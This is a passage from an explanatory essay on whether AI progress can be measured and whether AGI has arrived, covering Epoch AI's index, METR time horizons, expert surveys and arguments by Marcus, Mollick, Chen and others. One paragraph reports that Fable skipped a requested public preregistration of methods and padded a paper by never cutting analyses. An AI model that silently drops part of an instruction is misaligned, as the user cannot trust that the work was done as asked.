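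The single overall score also hides some unevenness. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three ahead in software engineering. At a rate of 15 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. This is mild evidence that the abilities can improve separately, though the gap is small compared with the 43 points that separate Astra from GPT-4.

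### Task length and the top of the scale

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. More recent estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

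METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that point. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, helps explain why. It finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about six percentage points of the total score. A model that solved 88% of the tasks could therefore double its horizon only twice more before it ran out of tasks, and luck on a few of the longest tasks could add many hours to its measured horizon.

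A model's estimated horizon can also fall when it does better on short tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the short tasks it failed, its estimate would have been about a quarter lower. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and perfect results on the short ones make the curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. A sudden change in the best models could now go unnoticed, or the method could create the appearance of one.

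### Why a steady line may come from the scale

The same essay's deeper objection is that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so claims that progress is steady, accelerating or sudden all depend on the choice of scale.

The spacing of models on Epoch AI's scale depends on the S-shaped curve used to link capability to scores, although Epoch describes the scale as linear and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive at any level. With this curve, on a benchmark of average steepness, a rise from 27% to 50% might count as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If every benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would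 determine only the models' order.

Minutes, the unit METR uses for its time horizons, are a strange unit of capability. METR's current figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, an increase of 426. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5.

The essay suggests that the exponential trend may arise because the time people need for a task seems to multiply as the task gets harder. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take a beginner months of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as intelligent. Steady improvement in a model would then appear as exponential growth in the length of tasks it can complete. Task length still matters to employers, who pay wages by the hour.

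The two measures may describe the same progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the recent estimates. The index rises in a straight line and the horizon curves upwards, but neither is the one true shape of progress.

Both measures also sped up in 2024, but the essay suggests that the makeup of the tests could explain this. Around that time, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest. These benchmarks separate good models from slightly better ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones did, so gains in those subjects could look like a leap in general ability. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter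 are mostly brief single actions, and the trend bends at about the point where models finish those and start on longer tasks.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, as the essay concedes. WeirdML, a single benchmark that would not have this problem, shows no speed-up in 2024. But a benchmark could also miss a real speed-up if it depended little on reasoning. Researchers could check whether progress also sped up on tests that were finished before 2024 and that models were still failing.

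Progress in the same game can look like a leap to mastery or a slow start, depending only on the difficulty setting. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which one bad decision can ruin a long run. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months, and Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

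### Claims about Astra, and what testers found

After OpenAI released Astra, Brockman said that he thought AGI was here, and Huang said that it "has arrived". But Lee's figures put Astra close to the existing trend, only two points above Fable 5.1, a lead equal to less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

AGI Society compared the available results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The difference is hard to interpret because some tests are harder than others. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly tested Astra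 on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of claims about AI, disputed that Astra was AGI. In his reply to Huang, he cited ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen earlier, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This test measures breadth, and its threshold could as easily have been seven, but they set it in advance, so nobody can change it to suit a particular model.

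The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed another test on the society's list, which is whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid for. Epoch AI ran a small version of this test using its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without help.

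Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the available marks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. No model reliably met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. The leading models were good at coding and data analysis, and weaker when they had to design an informative experiment or decide what a result meant. Epoch AI then tested newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again none met the standard, not even the two at the top of its index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

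Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, but others have noticed similar weaknesses. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In November 2026 he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there and called it "jagged AGI". Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a console with six games on the first attempt, without public instructions.

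When Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a famously difficult literature course, Fable produced an accurate but joyless website, then a childish game with bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint but never found one on its own. It also wrote an economics paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and cut nothing. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, which it did not do.

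In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that OpenAI's model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

These are individual impressions, and Mollick isn't sure how much of his trouble came from differences in taste or from vague instructions. Still, the reports all describe models that are worse at judging work than at producing it. Judgement is partly self-modelling, since a writer has to notice that her own draft is dull. An assembly theorist could call judgement a missing component that people can often supply, as Mollick did with a few sentences of feedback. A threshold theorist could say that general intelligence consists of judgement, but would then have to explain how a system without it designed a good study.

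One result from November fits the threshold position better. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than its earlier models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, in a simulation of a two-armed robot, the model beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. If this is right, ability spread to a field far from text. But this is the company's own claim, and outsiders can't check how much related material was in the training data.

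Mollick had already applied the phrase "jagged AGI" to o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. His main reservation then was that the models were unreliable. By November 2026 his main reservation was no longer about simple errors, but the phrase still fitted. Because the label covers models 19 months apart, it can't mark the date when AGI arrived.

### Two arguments that there is no line to find

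Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

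Chen and colleagues judge AI as people judge each other, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Erika Johnson of the University of California describes three levels of this evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the middle level. They don't require a system to be perfect, to have a body or to set its own goals.

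The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not only on how good they are. A huge table with a suitable answer to every possible question would behave well without being intelligent. He is right about the principle, but such a table could not exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of 50 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that answers well across so many subjects has to use some shorter method, so good answers are evidence of such a method.

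Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, yet they dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. As with the breadth scores, the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, the shorter method could be one general process or thousands of specialised ones. Their argument is about whether to call the models generally intelligent, not about how the models gained their abilities.

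Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Its builders knew at once that it worked, and it changed the world immediately. AI affects the economy only as businesses develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, a process that took decades with electricity and computers. Definitions of AGI describe a system's properties, but people care about its effects, and the two are only loosely related. They conclude that we could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

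This is a good reason not to expect an economic shock on the day of an announcement. It is less convincing for AI that does AI research, because such a system would not need to spread beyond the company that built it. It also leaves open how general capability arises, since a technology can work in a new way and still have little economic effect at first, as the transistor did in 1947.

Defenders of the threshold view can make a similar reply to the smooth index, because Ruthenis allows for a core that forms before it affects performance. They could suggest that a core formed in 2024 and slowly gained strength, which would change the slope of the index without a jump. Since they could say the same about any other year, the suggestion is useful only if researchers look inside models from before and after the change. For example, researchers could search for a J-space in open models from both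 periods and test whether a wider range of tasks depends on it in the newer ones.

### What experts expect

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning models were new at the time of the survey, so it is unclear what would count as a current approach now.

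In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) when they expected AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

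Both surveys record opinions about what will work and when, which are not evidence of how general capability arises. Someone who expects scaling to fail because AI still needs better memory would have given the same answer on the 2025 survey as someone who thinks AI lacks the core of general intelligence altogether.
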